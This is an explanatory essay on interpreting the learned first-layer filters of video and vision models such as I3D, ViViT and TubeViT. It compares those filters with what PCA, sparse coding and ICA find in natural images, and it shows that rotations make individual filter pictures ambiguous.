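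In *Learning Spatiotemporal Features with 3D Convolutional Networks*, Tran, Bourdev and colleagues (2014) trained C3D, a 3D convolutional network, to sort about a million sports videos into 487 categories. Its filters measure only 3 by 3 by 3, too small to make informative pictures, so they used deconvolution. This method takes the clips that most strongly activate a unit and works backwards through the network to show which pixels were responsible. In the second convolutional layer, they found units that respond to moving edges and blobs, changes of shot, and changes in colour or edge orientation.

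These pictures show units beyond the first layer. By the second layer, a C3D unit covers five frames and 8 by 8 pixels, and the signal has already passed through one nonlinear step, so the unit could have built a movement detector from flickering first-layer filters. The pictures also show parts of real clips, which contain movement whether or not the unit depends on it. Tran and colleagues provide better evidence that C3D-style networks use information across time. They trained smaller versions for comparison, and the version whose filters each covered one frame was clearly less accurate at recognising actions than the versions with filters of three, five or seven frames. But this test changed every layer at once, so it doesn't show how much the first layer contributed.

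Where researchers did draw the weights themselves, the pictures could be hard to interpret. *Learning Temporal Regularity in Video Sequences* (2016) describes its filters as resembling random patterns, with faint horizontal and vertical lines that may indicate movement. The filters are up to ten frames long, but the figure shows only the first three frames of each, so a pattern that shifts slowly from frame to frame could easily be missed.

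### The conflicting evidence from I3D

I3D is the best-documented case. In *Quo Vadis, Action Recognition?*, Carreira and Zisserman (2017) made it by "inflating" a network for still images, which meant copying each image filter into every frame, as ViViT later did. The inflated network gives the same output as the original on a clip that repeats one photograph. They then trained one copy of the network on colour frames and another on optical flow from Kinetics, a collection of YouTube clips about ten seconds long, each labelled with one of 400 human actions.

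Carreira and Zisserman printed all 64 first-layer filters from both copies of their model, colour and optical flow, beside the image filters they started from. Each filter covers 7 by 7 pixels and 7 frames. They saw "rich temporal structure", which must have come from training on video, since every filter started as seven identical frames. The colour filters no longer resembled the originals, while the flow filters stayed closer to them, which Carreira and Zisserman found curious. Possibly the flow filters changed less because optical flow already contains the movement, so comparing frames in the first layer is less useful.

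Xie, Sun and colleagues (2017), in *Rethinking Spatiotemporal Feature Learning*, examined an I3D model trained on the same collection and came to nearly the opposite conclusion. For four layers, they plotted the size of the weights in the filters' central frame and in the frames on either side. In the lower layers, the weights outside the central frame clustered tightly around zero, so Xie and colleagues concluded that these filters "essentially ignore the temporal dimension". In the higher layers, the weights were spread more evenly over the frames.

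Both observations can be true. The plots cover the centre frame and one frame on either side, which fits I3D's three-frame filters but not its seven-frame first layer. The "low-level" filters are therefore probably from the layers just above the ones that Carreira and Zisserman printed. A plot of weight sizes for a whole layer can also fail to reveal a few filters whose weights change strongly from frame to frame. Neither paper reports how many filters contain a moving pattern.

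To test how the models used the time dimension, Xie and colleagues also trained I3D and a version of it with single-frame filters on clips in the normal order, then tested both on clips played forwards and backwards. They used Kinetics and Something-something, a dataset whose categories include near-opposites such as pushing an object from left to right and from right to left.

| Model | Kinetics, forwards | Kinetics, backwards | Something-something, forwards | Something-something, backwards |
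|---|---|---|---|---|
| I3D | 71.1% | 71.1% | 45.8% | 15.2% |
| Single-frame filters | 67.0% | 67.2% | 34.4% | 35.2% |

When Something-something clips were played backward, I3D became far less accurate than the model with single-frame filters, so it had clearly been relying on the order of events. On Kinetics, reversal made no difference. This shows that a model has little need to track which way things move to predict Kinetics labels. The Kinetics model may still have had direction-selective filters, because a person jogging to the left and one jogging to the right have the same label, and a model could detect both directions and treat them alike. Most of the filters discussed in this section come from models trained on Kinetics, so a shortage of slanted patterns in them may reflect the labels as much as the architecture.

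In another experiment, Xie and colleagues replaced each three-dimensional filter with a flat spatial filter followed by a purely temporal one. Accuracy rose slightly, to 72.2% on Kinetics and 47.3% on Something-something. Something-something requires a model to distinguish directions of movement, which a single separable filter can't do. The layer can do it because each temporal filter takes in the outputs of many spatial ones and can add up several separable patterns, as in the worked example. The layer can therefore represent movement even though no moving picture is stored in it.

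Xie and colleagues also varied which layers had three-dimensional filters. On both collections, models with these filters only in the upper layers were often more accurate than models with them only in the lower layers, for the same amount of computation. In these networks, comparing frames seems to be more useful after earlier layers have detected some of what the frames contain.

### Filters that training barely changed

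In *Explainable 3D Convolutional Neural Networks by Learning Temporal Transformations*, Ras, Ambrogioni and colleagues (2020) inflated the image network GoogLeNet, trained it further to recognise 27 hand gestures, and drew its first-layer filters. Some of the filters they show hadn't changed at all, and others differed only slightly in colour from frame to frame. The network still reached 89.9% accuracy, which is a warning against reading too much into a filter picture.

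They suggest that a low learning rate kept the filters close to their initial values, and that spatial features alone might be enough for the task. The second suggestion doesn't follow from the picture, because the later layers also had three-dimensional filters and could have compared frames.

Ras and colleagues then designed a filter that is easier to interpret. The network learns the filter's first frame and produces each later frame by shifting, rotating and resizing the one before, so the pattern's movement can be read directly from the learned numbers. This version had about half as many weights but reached only 84.9% on the gestures. The average shift across the whole network was well under a tenth of a pixel per frame. The filters moved very little even though they could hardly change over time in any other way, although here too the starting filters came from an image model.

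Another approach is to generate the clip that a filter responds to most strongly. Li and Li (2025), in *Feature Visualization in 3D Convolutional Neural Networks*, argue that pictures of raw weights are intuitive but don't show how the filters interact with their input. They start from noise, optimise a clip for one filter, and then split the result into a still texture and a map of how each part moves. In I3D, C3D and a third network, many filters responded most strongly to textures that jitter, with neighbouring patches moving in different directions, rather than to patterns that slide as a whole. The examples come from later layers, and Li and Li judged them by eye because there is no correct answer to compare them with. The jitter may also come partly from starting with noise. *Understanding Video Transformers for Segmentation* describes an earlier study with optimised clips, which found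 local detectors for appearance and for movement, but in networks with a separate branch that received optical flow.

### How ViViT's starting point could shape its filters

Video transformers are also often initialized from image models, which affects how their filters look. ViViT describes two ways to do this: copying the image filter into every frame, or placing it only in the central frame. Both give filters that are separable in space and time, meaning that each is a fixed spatial pattern multiplied by a time course. The time course is flat in the first case and a single pulse in the second, so neither kind of filter is selective for direction of motion before training on video.

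The two starts respond differently to movement. Suppose the image filter is the row 1, 0, −1, 0 from the worked example. When the filter is copied over four frames, it averages them. Stripes that stand still in the matching position give 2, but stripes moving one pixel per frame give 0 because averaging blurs them out. With the central-frame start, the filter uses only one frame, so movement changes the response only by changing where the stripes are in that frame.

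Arnab and colleagues compared the options for starting weights on Kinetics, using tubes of four frames. Random weights reached 73.2% accuracy, copied filters 77.6%, and central-frame filters 79.2%. A model with the same number of tokens that took in eight single frames instead of eight layers of tubes reached 78.5%. The best tubes gained only 0.7 points over single frames, even though they covered four times as many frames.

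The six-point gap between the best and worst start is evidence that training didn't erase the effect of the starting point. But the gap may reflect how well each start suits the later layers, rather than how well the models represent movement. The later layers also came from an image model, and they work best on tokens like those they learned from. The central-frame start produces such tokens, the copied start produces blurred ones, and random filters produce tokens unlike any those layers were trained on.

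A short calculation shows why the original time course could survive. Let W_t be a filter's weights in frame t, and x_t the pixels of the patch in that frame. All the frames feed into one sum, so an error in the response affects each of them through the same factor g. With a learning rate η, one step of gradient descent changes the weights by

ΔW_t = −η g x_t

and the difference between the weights in frames t and s changes by

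Δ(W_t − W_s) = −η g (x_t − x_s)

If nothing in the patch moves or changes, x_t equals x_s and the difference stays the same. Only patches that change over time can alter the filter's time course, and their influence is weak in most video because video generally changes slowly, with a great deal of repetition between neighbouring frames, as *VideoMAE* (2022) describes. The calculation holds for ordinary gradient descent with momentum, which Arnab and colleagues used, but not for optimisers that rescale the step for each weight separately. It also leaves out weight decay, which shrinks every difference during training.

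Copied filters are therefore likely to end up as strips of nearly identical images, and central-frame filters as one strong image with fainter neighbours. A viewer could easily mistake the first kind for evidence that the model ignores movement, and the second for a detector of brief flashes. But filters can lose their starting pattern during training. I3D's colour filters started as copies and became unrecognisable. The lower-layer filters that Xie and colleagues measured also started as copies, but ended with most of their weight in the central frame, close to the starting weights that gave ViViT higher accuracy.

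### TubeViT's tubes

*Rethinking Video ViTs*, which introduced TubeViT in 2022, includes a picture of a video transformer's first-layer filters. TubeViT uses four shapes of filter in parallel rather than inflating image filters. Three of the shapes span several frames, and all the resulting tokens go to one standard vision transformer.

A tube's shape affects which movements a single filter can follow from one edge of the tube to the other. The last column of this table shows each tube's width divided by its number of frames.

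| Frames × height × width | Duration at 15 frames a second | Speed that crosses the tube once |
|---|---|---|
| 16 × 4 × 4 | 1.07 s | 0.25 pixels per frame |
| 8 × 8 × 8 | 0.53 s | 1 pixel per frame |
| 4 × 12 × 12 | 0.27 s | 3 pixels per frame |
| 1 × 16 × 16 | one frame | none |

Three pixels per frame is 45 pixels a second, about the speed of a person who takes five seconds to walk across a 224-pixel image. A pattern of repeated stripes can move faster and still stay within the tube, so these speeds aren't strict limits. But a small blob moving at three pixels per frame leaves the 4-pixel tube almost immediately, so it appears there only as a flash.

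The tubes are also sparse. Successive tubes of the same shape start 32 pixels apart in height and width, which leaves gaps between them, and the single-frame patches cover only one frame in 32. A clip of 32 frames at 224 by 224 pixels produces 559 tokens, less than a tenth as many as in a model that cuts up every frame. To reduce the number of weights, TubeViT gives two of the tube shapes fewer filters and joins the responses from several positions into one token. The Base model, whose tokens have 768 entries, has only 384 different filters of 8 by 8 by 8 and 192 of 16 by 4 by 4.

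The model trains on photographs from ImageNet and videos from Kinetics together. Photographs pass only through the single-frame patches, while videos pass through both patches and tubes, so the tubes learn from video alone. This could affect the filter pictures, because the patches already supply the still appearance of a scene, which may leave the tubes freer to specialise in change. A model with only one shape of tube has to represent both appearance and change with the same filters.

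The figure shows "a selected set" of patches and tubes, according to its caption. The preprint doesn't explain how they were selected, and its one sentence about the figure only introduces it. Google Research's blog post about the model, *Sparse video tubes for joint video and image vision transformers* (2023), says that the patches detect common features such as edges and colours, and that the tubes capture "basic shapes and how they may change over time".

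That description leaves open whether the tubes detect movement, since a shape that fades or reverses its contrast in place also changes over time. In the same post, Google Research explains that the longer, narrower tube captures mostly temporal information and the cube-shaped one captures spatial and temporal information equally, but this describes the tubes' dimensions, not their learned weights. The figure shows that some tubes have a recognisable pattern that varies over the frames. It doesn't show how common such tubes are, because it comes with neither a count of moving patterns nor a rule for choosing which filters to show.

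### Do TubeViT's tubes improve accuracy?

If we can't tell from the pictures whether the tubes matter, we may be able to tell from accuracy. *Rethinking Video ViTs* compares the accuracy of several variants of the Large model on Kinetics-600, a larger version of the dataset used for I3D.

| First layer | Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse tubes and patches | Kinetics only | 85.6% |
| Sparse tubes and patches | ImageNet, then Kinetics | 90.4% |
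| Sparse tubes and patches | ImageNet and Kinetics together | 91.5% |
| Single-frame patches only | ImageNet and Kinetics together | 87.6% |
| Inflated 3D patches | ImageNet, then Kinetics | 88.4% |

The tubes outperform both alternatives. The model with inflated patches trained on the two collections in turn, so it should be compared with the tube model that did the same, which scored 90.4%. The tubes' advantage is then 2.0 points, rather than the 3.1 points given by the highest score in the table. Their advantage over single-frame patches is 3.9 points, with joint training in both cases.

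Even these gaps can't be attributed to movement in the filters. Both alternatives cut up the clip densely, which produces many more tokens, and the researchers' own tests show that TubeViT loses accuracy above about 1,500 tokens, especially when it trains only on Kinetics. Some of the advantage may therefore come from having fewer tokens. The single-frame model can also still compare frames in its attention layers.

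Other results suggest that the exact patterns in the tubes aren't critical, at least for this task. In one test with the Base model, the researchers replaced the separate sets of filters with a single set of 8 by 8 by 8 filters, resized to fit each tube shape. Accuracy fell only from 84.5% to 83.8%. Resizing changes the speed a filter responds to most strongly, so one learned pattern can serve for several speeds. For example, a pattern that moves one pixel per frame in the cube moves a quarter of a pixel per frame after resizing to 16 by 4 by 4.

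The choice of shapes made little difference either. Accuracy ranged from 87.5% to 88.9% across seven combinations. In the cleanest comparison, replacing the single-frame patch with a 4×32×32 tube changed accuracy by 0.1 percentage points. Adding tubes had a larger effect, raising the Base model's accuracy from 78.4% with one tube to 85.4% with eight.

There is better evidence that the tubes' responses contain something useful. The researchers attached the tubes from a trained Base model to a Huge model that had learned only from photographs, then trained just the Huge model's last eight layers on video, and it reached 86.8% accuracy. When they also fed the tubes' raw responses straight into one of the late layers, through a connection whose strength the model could learn, accuracy rose to 89.7%, not far below the 91.8% of a model trained in full. So the output of the tube filters was still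 useful to layers near the end of a much larger network. This test doesn't show whether the useful part was movement or a fresh copy of the scene's appearance.

All these comparisons use Kinetics-600. I3D was equally accurate on the smaller Kinetics dataset when clips were played backwards, so if Kinetics-600 is similar, it is a poor test of whether direction-selective filters help. The order of events matters most on Something-Something v2, where TubeViT also did well, scoring 76.1%, but *Rethinking Video ViTs* doesn't compare tubes with single-frame patches on that dataset.

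### Scoring a filter for movement

Two measurements on the weights could replace the judgement by eye. The first is separability, which can be measured by arranging the filter's weights in a table with one row per frame and one column per pixel and colour. A singular value decomposition, a standard method, then splits the table into separable parts in order of size. If the largest part accounts for all of the squared weights, the filter is a single picture multiplied by one number per frame. In the four-frame example, the largest part accounts for exactly half.

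A low score isn't enough to show movement, because noise is not separable either. In a two-frame filter with hundreds of independent random weights, the largest part also accounts for only about half. So a second score is necessary, for direction. Apply the filter to rightward stripes in all starting positions, average the squared responses, and call the result R. Do the same for leftward stripes to get L, and add up both over many stripe widths and orientations. The score

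(R − L) / (R + L)

is 1 for the rightward filter in the example, −1 for its leftward twin, and 0 for any separable filter. For random weights it is usually close to 0. Filters that move up or down need the same test with the stripes turned.

Both tests can be run with only a model's stored weights and no video. Running them before and after video training would show how much of a ViViT filter is left over from its image model. Comparing models trained on Kinetics with models trained on Something-something would show whether labels that depend on the direction of movement produce filters that also depend on it.

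## What the statistics of natural images and videos predict

The stripes and colours in a trained filter may come from the model's task or just from what photographs look like. One way to tell is to analyse the same pixels without a model or labels and see which patterns still appear. Researchers had done much of this work by 1998, for both still images and video.

### How much a filter's response varies

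Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, and so do the red, green and blue values of a single pixel. The covariance matrix C records these similarities. Its entry C_ij is the average over many patches of

(x_i − m_i)(x_j − m_j)

where m_i is the average value of pixel i. When i and j are the same pixel, the entry is that pixel's variance. A filter's response is a weighted sum of pixels, and squaring a weighted sum gives one term for every pair, so the variance of the response is

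wᵀCw = Σ w_i w_j C_ij

where w is the filter's list of weights and the sum runs over all pairs of pixels.

If two neighbouring pixels each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.95, the sum filter, (1, 1)/√2, has a response variance of (1 + 1 + 2 × 0.95)/2 = 1.95. The difference filter, (1, −1)/√2, is the smallest possible edge detector. Its response variance is only (1 + 1 − 2 × 0.95)/2 = 0.05, so its typical response is about six times weaker. Both filters are scaled to length 1 to make the comparison fair.

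The same thing happens with colour. Suppose the three channels each have a variance of 1 and every pair has a correlation of 0.9:

| Filter | Red, green and blue weights before scaling | Response variance |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 1, 1, 1 | 2.8 |
| Red against green | 1, −1, 0 | 0.1 |
| Blue against yellow | −1, −1, 2 | 0.1 |

Rescaling each filter for display hides these differences. The brightness filter and the blue-yellow filter look equally vivid, although the brightness filter responds about five times as strongly to ordinary photographs. To find how much a filter's output varies, we have to compute wᵀCw from the stored weights and a sample of patches.

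### Why principal components look like waves

In terms of C, the first principal component of a set of patches is the direction of length 1 with the largest wᵀCw.

In a large collection of photographs, a pattern can turn up anywhere in a patch, so the covariance of two pixels depends mainly on how far apart they are and in which direction. For a single row of pixels we can write it as c(i − j). If the row joins up at its ends to form a ring, multiplying C by a wave cos(kj) gives

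Σ_j c(i − j) cos(kj) = cos(ki) Σ_d c(d) cos(kd)

because c is the same for d and −d. The result is the original wave multiplied by a number. A direction that C only stretches is a principal component, and the number is its variance. For a ring of four pixels with a correlation of 0.95 between neighbours and 0.92 between opposite pixels, the components are:

| Wave before scaling | Response variance |
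|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 3.82 |
| 1, 0, −1, 0 | 0.08 |
| 0, 1, 0, −1 | 0.08 |
| 1, −1, 1, −1 | 0.02 |

*Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems* (Park, 2024) derives the same link between principal components and waves for grids of any dimension. Real patches don't wrap around at their edges, so their principal components are only approximately waves.

These waves contain no information about edges. *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (Olshausen and Field, 1996) computed the principal components of 8 by 8 patches from natural scenes. The first few look oriented only because each combines a small number of coarse waves, which account for most of the variance in natural scenes. Images that match natural scenes in strength at each frequency, but have the positions of their waves scrambled, look like clouds, yet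 their components look identical. An edge exists only where many waves line up at one place, and covariance doesn't depend on how waves line up.

Covariance compares pixels only in pairs, which isn't enough to capture lines. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Natural image statistics and efficient coding*, demonstrated this with a picture of squiggly lines. They measured how every pair of pixels up to eight pixels apart varied together, then generated a new image with the same pair statistics, which contained no lines. When they matched the statistics of 3 by 3 blocks of pixels, short oriented lines reappeared.

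### Why sets of filters give waves too

The same algebra applies when we compute principal components from a model's filters instead of from image patches. Suppose the set contains one pattern g at every position s. The covariance of the weights at positions x and y is then proportional to

Σ_s g(x − s) g(y − s)

which depends only on x − y, just as before (leaving aside the average filter, which is uniform). The components are waves again, whatever g looks like.

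On the ring of four pixels, the small edge detector (1, −1, 0, 0) and its three shifted copies have the first principal component (1, −1, 1, −1), followed by (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1), each with half as much variance. A second set, made up of exactly these three waves and their negatives, has the same components in the same proportions. The principal-component pictures of the two sets are therefore identical, even though the first set contains only local edge detectors and the second only patterns that span the whole ring.

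Neuroscientists have met the same problem in brain recordings. An appendix to *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* gives an example in which every neuron's response is the same bell-shaped curve, shifted randomly in time. The leading components resemble a series of waves, although no neuron oscillates. In *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, Dyer and Kording (2023) warn more generally that such methods optimise one statistical property of the data, which may not match the most intuitive explanation.

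Training can also pass the covariance of the patches on to the filters directly. Adding up the gradient steps from the ViViT calculation gives a filter's total change as a weighted sum of patches x_n:

w_end − w_start = −η Σ g_n x_n

Suppose the error signals g_n were random numbers unrelated to the images. If the pixel values average zero, the changes across many filters would have a covariance proportional to C, so their principal components would be those of the image patches. Smooth waves could therefore appear even if the model had learned nothing useful. The limits of the ViViT calculation apply here too.

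The wave-like figure that Dosovitskiy and colleagues published for ViT-L/32 could therefore come from Gabor filters, small edge detectors or full-patch waves. It shows which frequencies and colours the filters emphasise as a group, but one has to plot the filters individually to see their shapes.

### The colours of ImageNet

Alsallakh and colleagues computed the principal components of 3.1 million patches from ImageNet, each 11 by 11 pixels to match the filters in AlexNet's first layer. The first 15 components included two colour directions, orange against blue and green against violet, and AlexNet's colour filters largely follow the same two. Judging by eye, an analysis of the pixels without any training therefore comes close to predicting which colours AlexNet's filters oppose.

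The two colour-opponent directions don't account for equal shares of the variance in natural images. Alsallakh and colleagues also analysed 50,000 ImageNet objects, cropped and shrunk to 40 by 40 pixels. Overall brightness accounted for about 24% of the variance, orange against blue for 3.3%, and green against violet for 1.24%. The two colour directions had equal variance in the example with equal correlations, but they differ if red and blue are less correlated with each other than with green. Lowering only the red-blue correlation, from 0.9 to 0.8, gives orange-blue a variance of 0.2 and green-violet about 0.07.

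The leading components also depend on what the photographs show. In Places365, a collection of scenes, horizontal bands dominate the leading components, and green against violet doesn't appear among the first 15. Filters trained on landscapes might therefore differ from filters trained on objects, even with the same model and training method.

Alsallakh and colleagues used the components to predict how much a classifier depends on each colour channel. Since orange-blue varies more than green-violet, they expected that removing blue would reduce accuracy more than removing green. To test this on ResNet-18, a convolutional network with 69.7% accuracy on ImageNet, they replaced one channel with the average of the other two. Accuracy fell to 62.1% without green and 60.6% without blue, as predicted, but it fell furthest, to 56.5%, without red. They attribute this to red contributing to both colour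 directions, which is plausible but wasn't part of the prediction.

### Sparse coding

To get localised filters from data alone, a method has to use more than pairs of pixels. Olshausen and Field's sparse coding does this by describing each patch with as few active patterns as possible. It models a patch I as a sum of patterns φ_i in amounts a_i, and minimises

Σ (I − Σ a_i φ_i)² + λ Σ S(a_i/σ)

The first term is the error in rebuilding the patch, summed over its pixels. The second is a penalty that grows with the amounts used. S can be the absolute value, σ is a scaling constant, and λ sets the weight given to sparseness. For each patch, the method first finds the best amounts, then adjusts the patterns slightly to reduce the remaining error.

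An example shows why the sparse penalty can favour local patterns. Suppose only the first pixel on the ring of four is bright, giving (1, 0, 0, 0). A code with one pattern per pixel represents this with a single amount of 1, while a code made of the four waves, each scaled to length 1, uses amounts of 0.5, 0.71, 0 and 0.5. The squares add up to 1 in both codes, so variance alone doesn't distinguish them. The absolute values add up to 1 in the first code and 1.71 in the second, so the sparse penalty is lower for the local patterns.

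Olshausen and Field trained 192 patterns on grey patches from ten photographs of natural surroundings in the American northwest. The patches were 16 by 16 pixels, the same width and height as a typical vision transformer's. Almost all the patterns were localised, oriented and tuned to a limited range of frequencies, much like Gabor filters. Their average length-to-width ratio was 1.3, compared with about 2 for the receptive fields of simple cells.

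The Gabor patterns reflect structure in natural photographs, because the method doesn't produce them from every kind of data. Olshausen and Field checked this with artificial images. The method recovered single pixels from images built from a few bright pixels, gratings from images built from a few full-width gratings, and Gabor patterns from images built from Gabor patterns.

### Independent component analysis

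In *The "Independent Components" of Natural Scenes are Edge Filters*, Bell and Sejnowski (1997) instead used independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for a matrix of filters W whose responses, u = Wx, are as statistically independent as possible, so that knowing one response reveals as little as possible about the others. Their version passes each response through an S-shaped curve and adjusts W to maximise the joint entropy of the outputs, a measure of how widely and evenly they spread over the possible combinations of values.

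Independence is a stronger requirement than zero correlation. Responses are uncorrelated with equal variance whenever WᵀW is proportional to the inverse of C, and many matrices meet that condition because rotating the responses leaves WᵀW unchanged. Rescaled principal components are one solution. Another is a set of tiny centre-surround filters that are shifted copies of one another, each with a peak one pixel wide. Requiring independence can single out one of these solutions because independence depends on all the statistics of the image, not just the covariance.

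Bell and Sejnowski trained ICA filters on 17,595 grey patches of 12 by 12 pixels from four photographs of trees, leaves and similar scenes. Their shorter account, *Edges are the 'Independent Components' of Natural Scenes*, sorts the 144 resulting filters roughly into one that responds to average brightness, 106 oriented filters and 37 small checkerboards. They also measured the kurtosis of the filters' responses, which is zero for a bell curve and high when most responses are near zero and a few are very large. It averaged 10.0 for the ICA filters and 3.7 for the principal components, so training for independence had also produced sparse responses.

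The filters ICA learns depend on how the images were preprocessed. On the original photographs, most had high spatial frequencies, because fine filters are small and it takes more of them to cover a patch. Bell and Sejnowski also ran ICA on Olshausen's images, which had been filtered to even out the strength of different frequencies and remove the finest detail. This produced filters at several scales, like Olshausen and Field's. Vision transformers usually receive pixels that have only been shifted and rescaled, so the results from the original photographs are the fairer comparison. A large share of high-frequency filters, as in the 16-pixel MLP-Mixer, therefore isn't by itself a sign of poor training. The lack of clear structure in the Mixer's filters is harder to explain this way, since ICA's fine filters are clean edges and checkerboards.

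The filters also resemble those of living cells, though researchers disagree about how closely. *Independent component filters of natural images compared with simple cells* (van Hateren and van der Schaaf, 1998) found a good match with cells in the macaque cortex in length, aspect ratio and the ranges of frequency and orientation. According to *Ideal Binocular Disparity Detectors Learned Using Independent Subspace Analysis*, Ringach later found important differences between the filters and the cells.

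ICA may also be a better tool than principal components for summarising a trained layer. *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks* (Dey, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) compared the two methods on the responses of 28 artificial Gabor filters to photographs. The filters differed in frequency, angle and phase (where the light and dark stripes fall). Principal components showed frequency and phase but did not show the angle, while ICA recovered all three. In the first layer of InceptionV1, a convolutional network, 16 independent components showed all seven properties that Dey and colleagues expected from earlier work, including four colour contrasts, while 16 principal components showed only five. The researchers judged the results by eye, knowing what they were looking for, and they warn of confirmation bias.

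### Movement without labels

Methods trained on still images can't produce filters selective for direction. In *Independent component analysis of natural image sequences*, van Hateren and Ruderman (1998) applied ICA to video of natural scenes, without labels for actions or directions. The resulting filters resemble stripes drifting inside a stationary window, a pattern slanted in space and time that detects movement. The corresponding components, from which the method reassembles a clip, look like moving edges or bars. The filters covered a range of scales in both space and time, and coarse filters generally preferred faster movement than fine ones.

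Principal components couldn't have shown this. If leftward and rightward movement are equally common, the waves cos(kx − ωt) and cos(kx + ωt) have the same variance. Their sum, 2 cos(kx) cos(ωt), which flickers in place, does too once it is scaled to the same length. All three are equally valid components, so sampling noise or the borders of the tube determine which a program returns. The same ambiguity arises for a set of video filters that contains shifted and mirrored copies of each pattern, so its principal components could flicker even if every filter moved.

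Sparse coding and ICA match real neurons less well for video than for images. *Hierarchical temporal prediction captures motion processing along the visual pathway* points out that the filters these methods produce tend to be symmetric in time, while the responses of real neurons are asymmetric. This mismatch doesn't make the ICA filters a worse prediction for video transformers, because a patch projection receives the whole tube at once and doesn't have to respond quickly.

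### How informative is a Gabor filter?

One conclusion from this work is that Gabor-like filters are an efficient code for natural images, so any good model should find them. Results from other unsupervised methods give this conclusion some support. *Gaussian-binary restricted Boltzmann machines for modeling natural image statistics* describes a small neural network that modeled the probabilities of natural image patches and learned filters fairly similar to ICA's. Natural images may not even be necessary, because *Slow Feature Analysis on Retinal Waves Leads to V1 Complex Cells* reports that Albert and colleagues obtained simple-cell-like patterns by applying sparse coding to retinal waves, the spontaneous activity that crosses the retina before vision begins.

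But good models don't all learn such filters. The more accurate version of MLP-Mixer had filters that mostly lacked clear structure. DeiT III's and DINOv2's filters look different even though they were learned from the same photographs, which is evidence that filters depend on training as well as data.

It is also unclear why a patch projection would need an efficient code. Sparse coding and ICA optimize directly for sparse or independent responses, while a vision transformer is trained only on its final output. A 16 by 16 RGB patch has 768 values, so any 768 linearly independent filters preserve all of its information. The first layer of ViT-L/32 has too few filters to do this for its larger patches. Keeping the leading principal components would minimize the squared error in reconstructing those patches, and would discard mostly fine detail. But the model is trained to classify images,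 and a faint detail may matter more for that than a strong variation in brightness.

Researchers also disagree about how much oriented filters improve coding efficiency. *Natural Image Coding in V1* (Eichhorn, Sinz and Bethge, 2009) reports that some earlier studies found hardly any structure in natural images for a code to exploit beyond that between pairs of pixels, while others found that ICA more than doubled the benefit. If the gain is small, efficiency is a weak reason to expect oriented filters in every good model.

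For the most part, the mere presence of striped Gabor filters and opposed colours reveals little about a particular model. Methods that never recognise an object produce both, so finding them in a classifier is poor evidence that it recognises objects well or uses those filters in any particular way.

Pictures of the filters still have some use, because the statistics provide a baseline for comparison. One could run ICA on a sample of the model's own training patches, with the same preprocessing, and compare the two sets of filters for frequency, colour and direction of movement. The training task, the architecture or the starting weights would then have to explain the differences. For example, ICA on natural video produces moving filters, so finding them in a video transformer would be unsurprising. Xie and colleagues found I3D layers with most of their weight in a single frame, which is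 more informative because image statistics alone would not have predicted it.

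## Why a filter picture can differ from the feature the model detects

Comparing a model's filters with image statistics can show how the filters are unusual, but not which features the model uses. Later layers can mix the token's entries in any proportions, so a pattern they use may not appear in the picture of any single filter.

### Rotating the filters

Call the vertical-edge and horizontal-edge filters from the first worked example v and h, and replace them with two mixtures:

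```
(v + h)/√2                  (h − v)/√2
−1.4  −1.4    0     0         0     0   −1.4  −1.4
−1.4  −1.4    0     0         0     0   −1.4  −1.4
  0     0    1.4   1.4       1.4   1.4    0     0
  0     0    1.4   1.4       1.4   1.4    0     0
```

Neither mixture looks like a vertical or horizontal edge. A patch with a dark left half and a bright right half gave responses of 8 and 0 with the original filters, and gives 5.7 and −5.7 with the mixtures. But a later layer can recover the 8 by subtracting the second response from the first and dividing by √2.

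The same trick works on a whole transformer. Let R be a rotation, meaning here any square matrix with RᵀR = I, including reflections. We replace E by RE and apply R to everything else that contributes to the tokens: the constants b, the position vectors, the extra learned token that many models use for their final prediction, and the output of every attention layer and MLP. We then replace every matrix W that is applied to the tokens by WRᵀ. Since WRᵀRz = Wz, each later layer receives exactly the same numbers as before.

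Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, proved this for transformers that normalise each token by dividing it by its length. They used it to compress language models by rotating the tokens onto their principal components and deleting the directions in which the tokens varied least. This removed up to 25% of Llama 2 70B's parameters while keeping 99% of its performance on test tasks.

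Vision transformers usually have layer normalisation, which does more than divide:

LN(z) = γ ⊙ Mz/σ + β

M subtracts the token's average from every entry, and σ is the standard deviation of the entries. The learned gains γ and offsets β act on each entry separately (⊙ means entry by entry), so they would seem to rule out a rotation. But *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) gives formulas for folding them into the next layer. If that layer has weights W and constants c, then

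W LN(z) + c = (W diag(γ)) Mz/σ + (Wβ + c)

so we can treat W diag(γ) as the weights and Wβ + c as the constants. The division by σ can't be folded away, as *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) notes, because it differs from token to token. It is a single number per token, though, and the rotations that remain allowed don't change it.

The subtraction limits the choice of R. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the subtraction singles out the all-ones direction, in which every entry changes by the same amount. If R leaves the all-ones vector unchanged, then RM = MR and the argument still holds. In ViT-Base, R can still be any rotation of the remaining 767 dimensions, and such a rotation has 293,761 free angles. Ashkboos and colleagues avoid this limit by building the subtraction into the weights that write to the tokens.

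Because of layer normalisation, filter pictures can also contain a pattern that the model can't detect. For example, adding the same small picture of a face to all 768 filters shifts every entry of a patch's token by the same amount, and M removes this shift wherever a later layer uses the token. In the original design, which normalises before every block and again before the final prediction, the output stays exactly the same.

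Whether the rotation argument applies depends on the architecture. AlexNet and ConvMixer apply an activation function to each filter's response separately, so rotating the filters would change the output. MLP-Mixer has no activation function directly after its patch projection, but its next layer processes each token entry separately and includes an activation function. An arbitrary rotation therefore can't explain the untidy filters of Mixer-B/16, although later layers may combine the filters' responses.

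### What a rotation leaves unchanged

A singular value decomposition separates the part of E that R changes from the part it doesn't:

E = UΣVᵀ

The columns of V are patterns in pixel space, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others, so we can draw them like filters. Σ holds one strength, or singular value, for each pattern. U describes how the patterns are shared out among the filters, since filter k is the sum

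U_k1 σ_1 v_1 + U_k2 σ_2 v_2 + …

After the rotation,

RE = (RU)ΣVᵀ

The columns of RU still have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, so this is a singular value decomposition of the new matrix. The strengths and pixel patterns are unchanged, but the individual filters are different.

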